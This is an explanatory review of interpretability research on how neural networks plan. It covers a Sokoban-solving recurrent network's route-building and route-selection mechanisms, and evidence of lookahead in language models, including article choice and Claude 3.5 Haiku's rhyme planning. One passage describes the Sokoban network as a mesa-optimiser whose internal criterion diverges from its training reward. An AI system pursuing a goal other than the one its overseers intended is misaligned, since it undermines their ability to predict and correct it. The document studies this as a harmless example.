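To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one game step to the next, the researchers replaced the activations in these channels with the ones the network computes when it starts from a blank state and sees only the previous board. This removed anything the network had built up over earlier steps and left only what it can work out in a single step. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also repeated the test on random sets of 37 path channels, and the rate fell by 41.3%.

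They also edited the channels directly, at 10,000 moments from ordinary levels, to send the player or a box in a new direction. Edits to the box channels redirected the action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with probes in the best case from the 2024 study. The difference was much larger for the player's steps, at 53.2% with channels and 20.7% with probes.

### Building a route from both ends

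Because each update draws on neighbouring squares, it can extend a route by one square. The following rule for a "right" channel is a simplification, since the network spreads the work over several channels, three layers and a memory mechanism:

R(x) ← squash[ k·R(x) + f·R(x−1) + b·R(x+1) + T(x) + S(x) − w·D(x) ]

R(x) is the channel's activation on square x, and x−1 and x+1 are the squares to its left and right. T(x) is input from routes that turn a corner at x, S(x) is input from the board itself, and D(x) is the activation of the channels for the other directions on the same square. The weights k, f, b and w are positive, and "squash" keeps the result within fixed limits.

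Routes begin with S(x). The weights that process the board activate a few squares ahead of each box and a few squares leading up to each target, so route fragments appear at both ends. The weight f extends a fragment forwards, because a box pushed right from x−1 arrives on x, where the player could push it right again. The weight b extends a fragment backwards, because a box that must be pushed right from x+1 could have come from x. The researchers compare these weights to a transition model, the part of a planning program that specifies which situation follows from each action.

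The weights for turning corners are smaller than those for going straight, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it, then turn. Walls, targets and squares next to boxes contribute negative values, which stop the route from extending further. In one example, a route extends too far, onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative input from the target channels and the board cancels the excess.

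Other channels turn the box's route into steps for the player. To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it, so one of the "player down" channels copies a "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. Other weights find a path from the player to the box. A last group of channels picks out the step that starts from the player's current square. Once the player has taken that step, the new board cancels that part of the plan.

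This account explains an earlier observation by Bush and colleagues. Their network still formed routes between boxes and targets in levels with no player on the board, as one would expect if the fragments start from the boxes and targets. In some of these levels the plan later vanished, and nobody has explained why.

The network fails on very large boards because activations fade as a route grows, and training on small boards never required them to last longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored activations by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 squares, whereas it had previously failed from 16 × 16 onwards. A factor of 1.4 was less successful. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

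Route fragments tend to extend toward boxes and targets more than in other directions, provided that the boxes and targets are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. Why this happens is still unexplained. A search program would need a rule for choosing which options to explore, and some of the unlabelled channels may supply one.

### Abandoning a route that fails

The weights that extend a route can also undo it. If R(x+1) becomes negative because square x+1 is a wall, the term b·R(x+1) lowers R(x), which in turn lowers R(x-1). The weight f does the same in the other direction.

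Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 board. A fragment growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continues straight because the weights for that direction are larger, then turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. There the activation becomes strongly negative, and the negative values travel back along the fragment. At the junction, the straight direction weakens and the other direction becomes active. The fragment then grows along the new branch until it meets the one coming from the box. The correction takes about four game steps.

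When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of going back to the junction.

They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a square on a route lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. In the second group, negative values also come from the competition between directions and from rules that avoid deadlocks, which may explain the lower figure. Setting the neighbour to zero would have been a cleaner test, since a positive neighbour supports the square's activation whether or not the neighbour's negative value caused the loss.

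A network can revise a route by going back to a junction without comparing two routes. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an account of a small study that led to the Sokoban work, describes an even simpler case, in which the network never needs a candidate route. The mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two points. The network marks dead ends and works inwards from them, marking a junction once every branch except the way on has failed. The path is the part left unmarked at the end.

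### Two routes for the same box

To test competing routes directly, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the player can push a box to its target either down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are the same length. By the second internal step of the game, both appear in the box channels, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square.

The last term of the rule, −w·D(x), then determines which one the network keeps. On every square, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. Within about two game steps, "down" has won on the box's square and the other route is fading.

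A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a tiny advantage can settle the matter. Suppose that both directions start at 0.5 and that each update follows these two rules, with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1:

new down = 1.6 × down − 0.6 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.6 × down

| Update | Down | Right | Down, without inhibition | Right, without inhibition |
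|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lead is small at first and then grows quickly, because each drop in "right" also reduces how much it suppresses "down". In the last two columns, which leave out the 0.6 terms, both directions rise to the maximum.

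The real network behaved the same way. When the researchers set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues state that the network then cannot select a plan.

This evidence comes from a single symmetrical level built for the purpose. But the network applies the same weights on every square of every board, so two directions that are active on one square should compete in ordinary levels too. The paper gives no count of how often this happens. The mechanism does not seem specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting points and found the route-extending weights in all of them and the inhibition between directions in most. In the main network,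 the inhibition was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Before that, the directions had, if anything, strengthened one another.

### Later moves are not alternatives

Two directions active on the same square can both belong to one plan. For example, the player may push one box right from a square and, many steps later, push another box down from that square. The network has to represent both moves, and it does so in separate channels. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

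In this example, a long-term "down" channel is active on the square well before the first push. It feeds the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel blocks the signal. After the player pushes the first box, the short-term "right" channel switches off and the "down" signal passes into the short-term channel. Directions compete only in the short-term channels, so the network can hold a later move without it interfering with the present one.

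Adding up all the box channels would show two directions on the square both in this case and in the level with two routes. The network will carry out both moves in this case but drop one in the level with two routes, so only that level gives evidence of an alternative.

### Why the shorter route usually wins

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of the path channels determine which route the network keeps, and so play a part similar to that of a value function, which scores each option in a planning program. A route gains activation from both ends and loses it at obstacles, and the network settles on the route with the most activation.

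To find out what the activations measure, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the network at the start of a level. The routes would have had lengths of 13 and 7 when complete, but each lacked its last two squares. Both routes grew to reach the target, and the network settled on the longer one because it ran straight and so arrived with higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network settled on the shorter one.

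So total length did not decide which route won. The route that connects first wins or, if two connect at the same time, the one that is more active when it connects. Routes normally grow at the same rate from both ends, so the shorter one normally connects first, and the network settles on it without measuring the length of either route. The reward in training does depend on length. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so the six extra pushes on the longer route would lower the reward by at least 0.6 points, but the path channels did not reflect this difference.

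Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a harmless example of a network learning a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They present the Sokoban network as a real mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal search. In their account, the network prefers routes that connect early, while the reward favours routes with few steps. In ordinary levels, these two criteria almost always favour the same route.

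Other influences on the choice are harder to describe as value. In the symmetrical level, the network chooses "down" over "right" only because of a difference in weights. The researchers also report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In their talk, they use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

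### The dispute over search

Before anyone had analysed the weights, Bush and colleagues concluded from plans they decoded in handmade levels that the network searches in parallel from both boxes and targets. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor, which would block the player's way to another box and target, and then switches to a longer route. In another, for three internal steps it plans to push two boxes to the same target, and over the next two steps it redirects the only one that can reach a different target. When the researchers added a wall partway through a game to block an obvious route, the network formed a new plan.

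These are good examples of revision, and they suggest that the network reacts to what a plan would lead to, but they do not show rival routes side by side. In the examples that Bush and colleagues call parallel planning, the network mostly extends routes for different boxes or from different targets, and it may go on to use all of them. Bush and colleagues also mention that one layer sometimes holds a faulty version of a plan that is correct in the others. They suspect that these faulty versions are variations under consideration, which would be closer to a set of alternatives, but they did not test this.

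In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the network does not search, but said they had low confidence in it. They saw plans change during a game but did not find two plans present at once, a separate value for each plan, or any resemblance to a standard search algorithm.

The failure to find simultaneous plans now looks like a limit of the method. The probe assigned one direction to each square, so it would have shown two routes leaving the same box as a single direction. Its training data also left out the first five steps of each game, and in the level with two equal routes, the network settles on one well before those steps end.

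To look for a value attached to each plan, the team started with the network's estimate of future reward, which it produces alongside its move probabilities for use in training. Probes that read the whole board predicted this estimate almost perfectly, explaining 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation, depending on the layer. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The team hoped the single-square readings would show different values along different routes, but saw no such pattern.

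A simpler explanation fits the high scores. If a level is going to be solved, the remaining reward is roughly

value ≈ 10 + (boxes still to place) − 0.1 × (steps left)

leaving aside that training gives later rewards less weight. The number of steps left is close to the number of squares on the player's planned path. A probe can estimate that number by averaging the path activations over the board, and probes that received only such averages still accounted for 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation. The researchers concluded that the probes were probably counting squares.

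The negative result is therefore weak evidence against search. The probes learned to predict one overall estimate of expected reward at each moment, and were never trained on the value of a rejected plan. If the later paper is right, expected reward was also the wrong quantity to probe for, because it depends on the number of steps, while the activations that determine the choice of route do not depend on its length.

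The researchers compared the network with A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of partial solutions and always continues the one with the shortest estimated total length. If the network worked similarly, it should need more thinking time on levels where A* examines more positions. The relation was weak, but A* examines whole board positions one after another, while the network extends routes for all the boxes at once and treats each box largely on its own. Even if the network searches, there is little reason to expect it to need more time on the same levels as A*. The researchers also allowed that it might be searching with a different heuristic.

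The 2025 paper, which shares several authors with the 2024 study, agrees with Bush and colleagues and describes the algorithm as bidirectional search. The network is now known to meet more of the requirements in the group's own earlier definition. It generates partial plans, can hold more than one for the same box, and selects between them through a known mechanism. It is still unclear whether the network evaluates the plans' predicted outcomes. Negative values from a wall indicate that a route will fail, and contact with a target indicates that it will succeed. If that counts as evaluation, the network searches in a limited way, but the evidence does not show that it estimates how good each result would be.

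The corridor and shared-target cases are harder for either account to explain. In both, one box's route is bad because of its effect on another box, and the published algorithm deals mainly with one box at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues mention rules for avoiding deadlocks but do not describe them, and they cannot explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The network can also fail at this kind of problem, as in the level where it keeps putting two boxes on one target.

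### What becomes of the losing route

In the level with two equal routes, the network represents both the route it takes and the alternative at the same time. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for rival lines in chess, which came from averages over many positions, because both routes are visible within one game. The effect of removing the inhibition also shows that the second route was not just a noisy reading.

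Some evidence also suggests that the losing route affects the choice. Changing how many squares each route lacked changed which one won, so the outcome depends on the state of both. But the researchers had written those routes into the network. They have not reported letting two routes form naturally, then weakening the one about to win to see whether the other takes over, as we would expect from the inhibiting weights.

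The network evaluates some routes by a crude predicted result, rejecting them because they run into a wall. It rejects others only because another route connected earlier. In the symmetrical level, nothing is wrong with the losing route, and the network does not reject it because of a predicted outcome.

Inhibition removes the losing route within a few game steps, and the channels that store moves for later hold parts of the plan, not discarded options. The network can still return to a direction it has dropped, as it did at the junction in the large level, but the weights that extend routes could have rebuilt that branch from its neighbours. In one case from the 2024 study, the player had two equally good paths to a box, walked three steps to the right, then came back and went left. The network could have either kept the left path in memory or rebuilt it.

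The network may reject routes more often in ordinary play than these few levels show. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct the box channels from the current board and the network's later moves, and the correlation was only 66.4%. They list rejected plans among what this reconstruction would miss, along with the gradual growth of a plan and the split between short-term and long-term channels, but they did not measure how much each contributes to the mismatch.

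## Information about later words in language models, and when it counts as planning

A language model writes one token per forward pass, and training scores it only on how well it predicts the next token. Unlike the chess network, it can use the activations it computed at earlier tokens, so its computation at one word can help it predict a much later one. Researchers agree that these activations contain information about later words, but they disagree about when to call this planning.

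### Decoding tokens beyond the next one

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the activations at a single token reveal about the tokens after the next one. The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the activations at "in" from one layer and inserted them into a run on an unrelated, very general prompt. If the model then wrote "New York City", those activations must have carried information about more than the word "New".

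Ordinary prompts brought out little of this information, so the team trained a prompt made of ten lists of numbers instead of words to draw out as much as possible. With this prompt, the model correctly predicted the token after the next one more than 48% of the time. The test gave the model the token in between, so it already had "New" when it had to predict "York". A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens was right 20.1% of the time.

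Later tokens were easiest to recover from the middle layers, and the very next token from the last layer. Accuracy was also much higher on predictable text, at 95% where the model was over 90% confident of its next token and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. All the test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the 48% probably overstates how much one could recover at an arbitrary point in a text.

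### Preparing for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token would hold information about later ones. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes information because it will be useful at a later token, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes information that helps with the current prediction and also happens to be useful later.

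Training can produce pre-caching because it reduces the total error over a text:

total error = error(1) + error(2) + … + error(n)

Later predictions use the activations at earlier tokens, so a change to the computation at token 3 can reduce the error at token 10. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each token only to reduce the error at that token. Myopic training can still produce "breadcrumbs", which are features that help the current prediction and also happen to help later ones. But it doesn't reward "pre-caching", which is computing features that help only later predictions. The difference in performance between the two models therefore indicates how much pre-caching helps.

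The researchers first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads random numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, and at each position it has to give one of two answers:

y(n) = sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)), with probability p

y(n) = x(n), otherwise

An extra input tells the model which answer to give. The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but computing it immediately makes later answers much easier. The ordinary model learned to do this, and with p at 0.3 its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

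On real text the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained networks with 124 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. The average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. A version that could use nothing from earlier tokens scored 5.33. Small language models therefore seem to rely mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

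### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about entire responses. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes did better than chance on all six.

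Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but they leave open whether the activations they probed influence the response. A probe could also succeed by recognising the kind of prompt, since a hard medical question makes a wrong answer more likely and a request for an essay makes a long response more likely.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Probes trained on the activations at the end of one event could predict the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based on how often each type occurred overall. But compared with predictors that had only the text so far, the probes were clearly better only for the next event. An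 unresolved quarrel, for example, makes some later events more likely than others, and a reader could tell that from the text alone.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, tested whether the information that Dong and colleagues had found determines the animal in a story. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer, similar to the original result. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The same was true of the other models they tested. The information at the token where the probe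 succeeded was therefore rarely enough to determine the animal. The choice may depend on information at several tokens, since the rest of the original prompt was still available to the model.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen argue that claims about planning need to establish what a representation causes, not just what a probe can decode. Suppose that a model has read n tokens. Under their definition, it plans a word or concept t if it has an internal representation of t that meets both of these conditions:

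- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning words that prepare for t and allow it to fit.

Predicting later tokens with a probe is not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model does not need to plan any of them. A similar problem may affect *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which reports tests of models generating random samples. Probes did much worse on more distant tokens, but improved as more of the model's own output accumulated, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation in later tokens for a Llama model and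 close to 100% for a Qwen model. The paper treats this as stronger planning, but the output may simply have become more regular.

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition holds. But the next word is "is", which the model could predict without representing the capital. Unless the representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is", there is no backward planning. Backward planning is also doubtful in the animal stories. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do little to make it more likely.

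In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) similarly distinguish "planning-compatible" information, which a probe can detect, from places in the network where changing the information affects what the model writes.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, backward planning requires a later word to affect what the model writes before it. This differs from pre-caching, which produces information that may be useless for the current token. If a model chooses "an" because "accountant" will follow, its representation of "accountant" already helps it predict the current token. Even myopic training could reward that, so the small benefit from pre-caching in GPT-2 is not evidence against backward planning.

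### Choosing "a" or "an" before "accountant"

The simplest case in which Hanna and Ameisen found both kinds of planning is the choice between "a" and "an". A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose the article before it writes the noun. "Accountant" and "bookkeeper" both fit the description but take different articles, so to choose reliably, the model needs information about the particular word it will write, not just its meaning.

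The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Each prompt began with a completed example, such as a biologist described as someone who studies living organisms, so that the models would recognise the pattern. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The table also includes a similar task in which the model chooses between "is" and "are".

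| Parameters | Cases that require "an" | Cases that require "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always wrote "a" | Failed |
| 4 billion | Sometimes correct | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Correct more often | Always correct |
| 14 billion | Over 80% correct | Always correct |

When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models often wrote the expected noun, so these models did not fail simply because they could not produce it.

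To trace how the models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary models that imitate a network's MLPs. A transcoder converts an MLP's input h into a long list of features z, most of which are zero, and uses them to approximate the MLP's output:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and constants b. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. They can also calculate how much one feature contributes to later features and to each token's final score.

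In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article. They activate other features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seem simply to represent the word rather than being specific to planning.

The researchers then changed these features, using a program to select those that were active at "is" and that either raised the score of the expected noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it should have chosen "an" but had not, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to override it. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five did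 not improve the results, although setting random features to zero occasionally made them worse.

Amplifying the noun features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models can already use the noun to choose the article. When they fail, far fewer of the noun features are active than when they succeed. But amplifying a feature to five times its usual strength may put a network into an unnatural state, so setting the features to zero in the 14-billion-parameter model is better evidence of how that model normally chooses the article.

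### Blocking the indirect effects

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" without any learned step from the noun to its article. A token's score depends on how closely the final activations match that token's output vector. If the "accountant" features add a vector that happens to resemble the one for "an", they will raise its score directly. This effect, together with a general mechanism that promotes both articles after "is", could be enough for the model to choose the right article.

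Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while holding all other features at their original values, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Setting them to zero did much less harm than before, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the noun features' influence must therefore pass through later features, probably including those that promote a particular article.

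Another experiment helps establish forward planning. The researchers amplified the noun features while the models continued passages from unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. The features can therefore cause a model to write the noun, but they do not always promote an article when they are active.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single phrase

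Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as a single phrase spanning several tokens. It would then write "an" as the start of that phrase, much as it writes "New" as the start of "New York", without choosing the article to fit the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in the task with "is" and "are", where a stored phrase is a less plausible explanation. In a typical example, there are two cats, one goes away, and the model has to complete "Now, there" with "is 1". Setting the features for the number to zero made "is" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The smaller models often got the arithmetic right but the grammar wrong, writing sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

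This task has a weakness that the article task does not, because the feature for "1" also represents the answer to the subtraction. The model could choose "is" because only one cat is left, whether or not it is about to write the number. The article task avoids this problem because nothing about an accountant's work determines the first sound of the word "accountant".

Kim and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence against the idea of a stored phrase in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They studied three other models, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts from when processing each token, they found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. This direction correctly classified nearly all the words with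 misleading spellings, including "hour" and "university".

They then created 500 artificial tokens and placed each in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate into English. Changing only a token's position along the vowel direction changed the model's preference from "a" to "an". The model never saw these tokens in training, so it cannot have memorised their articles and must have used information about the tokens themselves. But each token was already in the prompt, so the model did not have to come up with the word on its own.

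Kim and Lee also adapted the Future Lens method to ordinary Wikipedia text. From the activations at the point where the model chooses the article, they predicted the word after it. The correct word was among their top five predictions in about 90% of cases. When they changed these activations along the direction corresponding to a vowel sound, the article switched in 84–90% of cases in the most responsive layers. This result is harder to interpret because "an" is a strong sign that a vowel sound will follow, so the direction may partly represent the article the model is about to write. Changing it could switch the article without affecting any forecast of the noun.

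These small models seem to do better than the smallest Qwen-3 models, which always wrote "a". But for the Wikipedia test, Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model had predicted both the article and the following word correctly, so their results show how models may choose an article when they succeed but don't measure how often they do.

Evidence from other languages is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen tested Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). The models wrote the feminine article "la" in at most about 60% of the cases that required it, and changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because few of them were active. They also tested Chinese measure words, which work somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, but the test used only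 ten sentences.

### The distance to the planned word

In the article task, the planned noun comes immediately after the word it affects. Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning across whole lines of verse. They suggest that planning is hard to learn and that ordinary training may do little to encourage it. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan worsens only its prediction of the article. Training in which models have to continue from their own mistakes might encourage more planning.

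The article experiments also leave open whether a model represents more than one possible noun. Hanna and Ameisen selected features for the expected noun, so their tests would not have found alternatives. A model might represent both "accountant" and "bookkeeper" at the word "is", with each favouring a different article. A test could remove the features for "accountant" and check whether the model then writes "a bookkeeper", and whether that depends on features for "bookkeeper" that were already active.

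When given the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun in only 30–40% of cases, which suggests that they often switched to another word. But they made the switch in a new forward pass, after processing the wrong article, so they may have found the other word only then.

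## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

In at least one poem, a language model represents two possible rhymes at once before it starts the line that will end in one of them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

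The researchers had expected the model to improvise this line, writing it word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

### From features to a graph of causes

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, as Hanna and Ameisen did in the article task. Theirs has 30 million features, and each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which imitates the original imperfectly.

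For each prompt, the researchers add whatever the features miss as fixed error terms. They also copy the attention patterns, which set how much information each token receives from the others, from the original model. On that prompt, the replacement then produces exactly the same output as Haiku. Because the errors and attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to feature t = Σ a(s) × w(s → t) + errors + a constant

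An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output. The arrow from an earlier feature s to a later feature t has weight a(s) × w(s → t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to t. The researchers start from a word such as "rabbit", follow the arrows backwards and remove those that contribute little. They then group features with related meanings by hand.

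The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why an attention head copied information from one token and not another. It also describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. After settling the features' labels and groups, the researchers tested these hypotheses by changing the features' activations in Haiku itself.

### Two candidates at the line break

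The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the newline token after "grab it". Features active at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote sounds from earlier in the word, such as the "ab" in "grab". At the end of the second line, the features for the candidate words contribute to features that make the model write "rabbit".

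The candidate features seem to be ordinary features that are also active when the model reads those words. In this poem they are active only at the line break, but the model can use them as it writes the second line.

The "rabbit" features also influence the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", they promote a group of features that usually come before comparisons, and these raise the probability of "like". When the researchers supplied "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit", Haiku completed the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features therefore affect both the last word and the words that lead up to it, which is forward and backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

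### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect of each change in two ways. In one test, they supplied the second line up to and including "starving" and looked only at how the model ended it. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line 500 times, sampling each word according to its probability. The table lists the most common endings.

| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Ending when the model writes the whole line |
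|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others about 1% or less |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
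| Suppress the sound and inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

Injecting "green" worked much better when the model could write the whole line than when it had to continue from "like a starving". In the first case, it produced lines that lead up to the new word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". In the second, it had to attach "green" to a phrase that would normally describe an animal.

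The edits were strong enough that general disruption to the model could explain some of the results. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to minus 10 or minus 15 times its normal activation, although a transcoder feature is never negative in normal use. They injected "green" at up to 15 times a reference level.

The researchers suppressed both candidate rhymes and injected "green" at one token at a time. The model wrote "green" only when they did this at the line break. If the edit simply pushed the model towards the word, it should have worked at other tokens too, so that explanation is less likely.

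The identified plan does not explain every line. About a third of the unedited lines end in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", and this share hardly changed when the researchers suppressed both candidates. The model may plan these endings with features the researchers did not identify, or it may improvise them.

### How many poems show a plan

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

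The researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme with "light". This shows that a word represented at the line break can usually determine the ending, even when it breaks the rhyme, but the 70% figure does not measure how often the model had planned an ending of its own.

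The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. A project report on Manifund, a site for funding research, says that Anthropic's evidence of planning in poetry comes from a single prompt. That criticism is fair for the detailed account of "rabbit" and "habit", though the test on 25 poems is broader. *What’s the plan?* (2026) has since reported similar circuits in other models.

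Two other cases in Lindsey and colleagues' study resemble the poetry case. Given a patient's symptoms, Haiku internally represented candidate diagnoses and used them to choose which further symptoms to ask about. When a user suggested an answer to a hard mathematics problem, Haiku sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. In the mathematics case, Haiku did not choose the target, because the user supplied it.

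### Whether the model compares "rabbit" with "habit"

"Rabbit" and "habit" are both active as candidates at the same token in the same forward pass, so one is not a revision of the other. "Habit" also has its own effect on how the line ends. With only "rabbit" suppressed, 26% of lines ended in "habit", but with both suppressed, almost none did. It is less clear how the model chooses between them.

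When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after "like a starving", the probability of "habit" rose from 19% to 95%. This may look as if the model fell back on its second choice, but the two words had shared all the probability between them. With "rabbit" gone and nothing else changed, the share of "habit" would be

19 / (100 − 81) = 100%

Any model that started from the same two probabilities would behave in much this way, whether or not it had compared the words.

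When the model wrote the whole line, "habit" did not take over. Its share fell from 34% to 26%, while that of "it" rose from 34% to 44%. Suppressing "rabbit" reduced its share from 22% to 2%. If the other endings had gained in proportion to their original shares, "habit" and "it" would each have risen to

34% × (100 − 2) / (100 − 22) ≈ 43%

The word "it" ended up close to this figure and "habit" well below, so suppressing "rabbit" seems to have weakened "habit" as well. The words share most of their sounds and letters, and their features may partly support each other. The graph offers some evidence for this, since Lindsey and colleagues report that the candidate features, apparently including those for "habit", help promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

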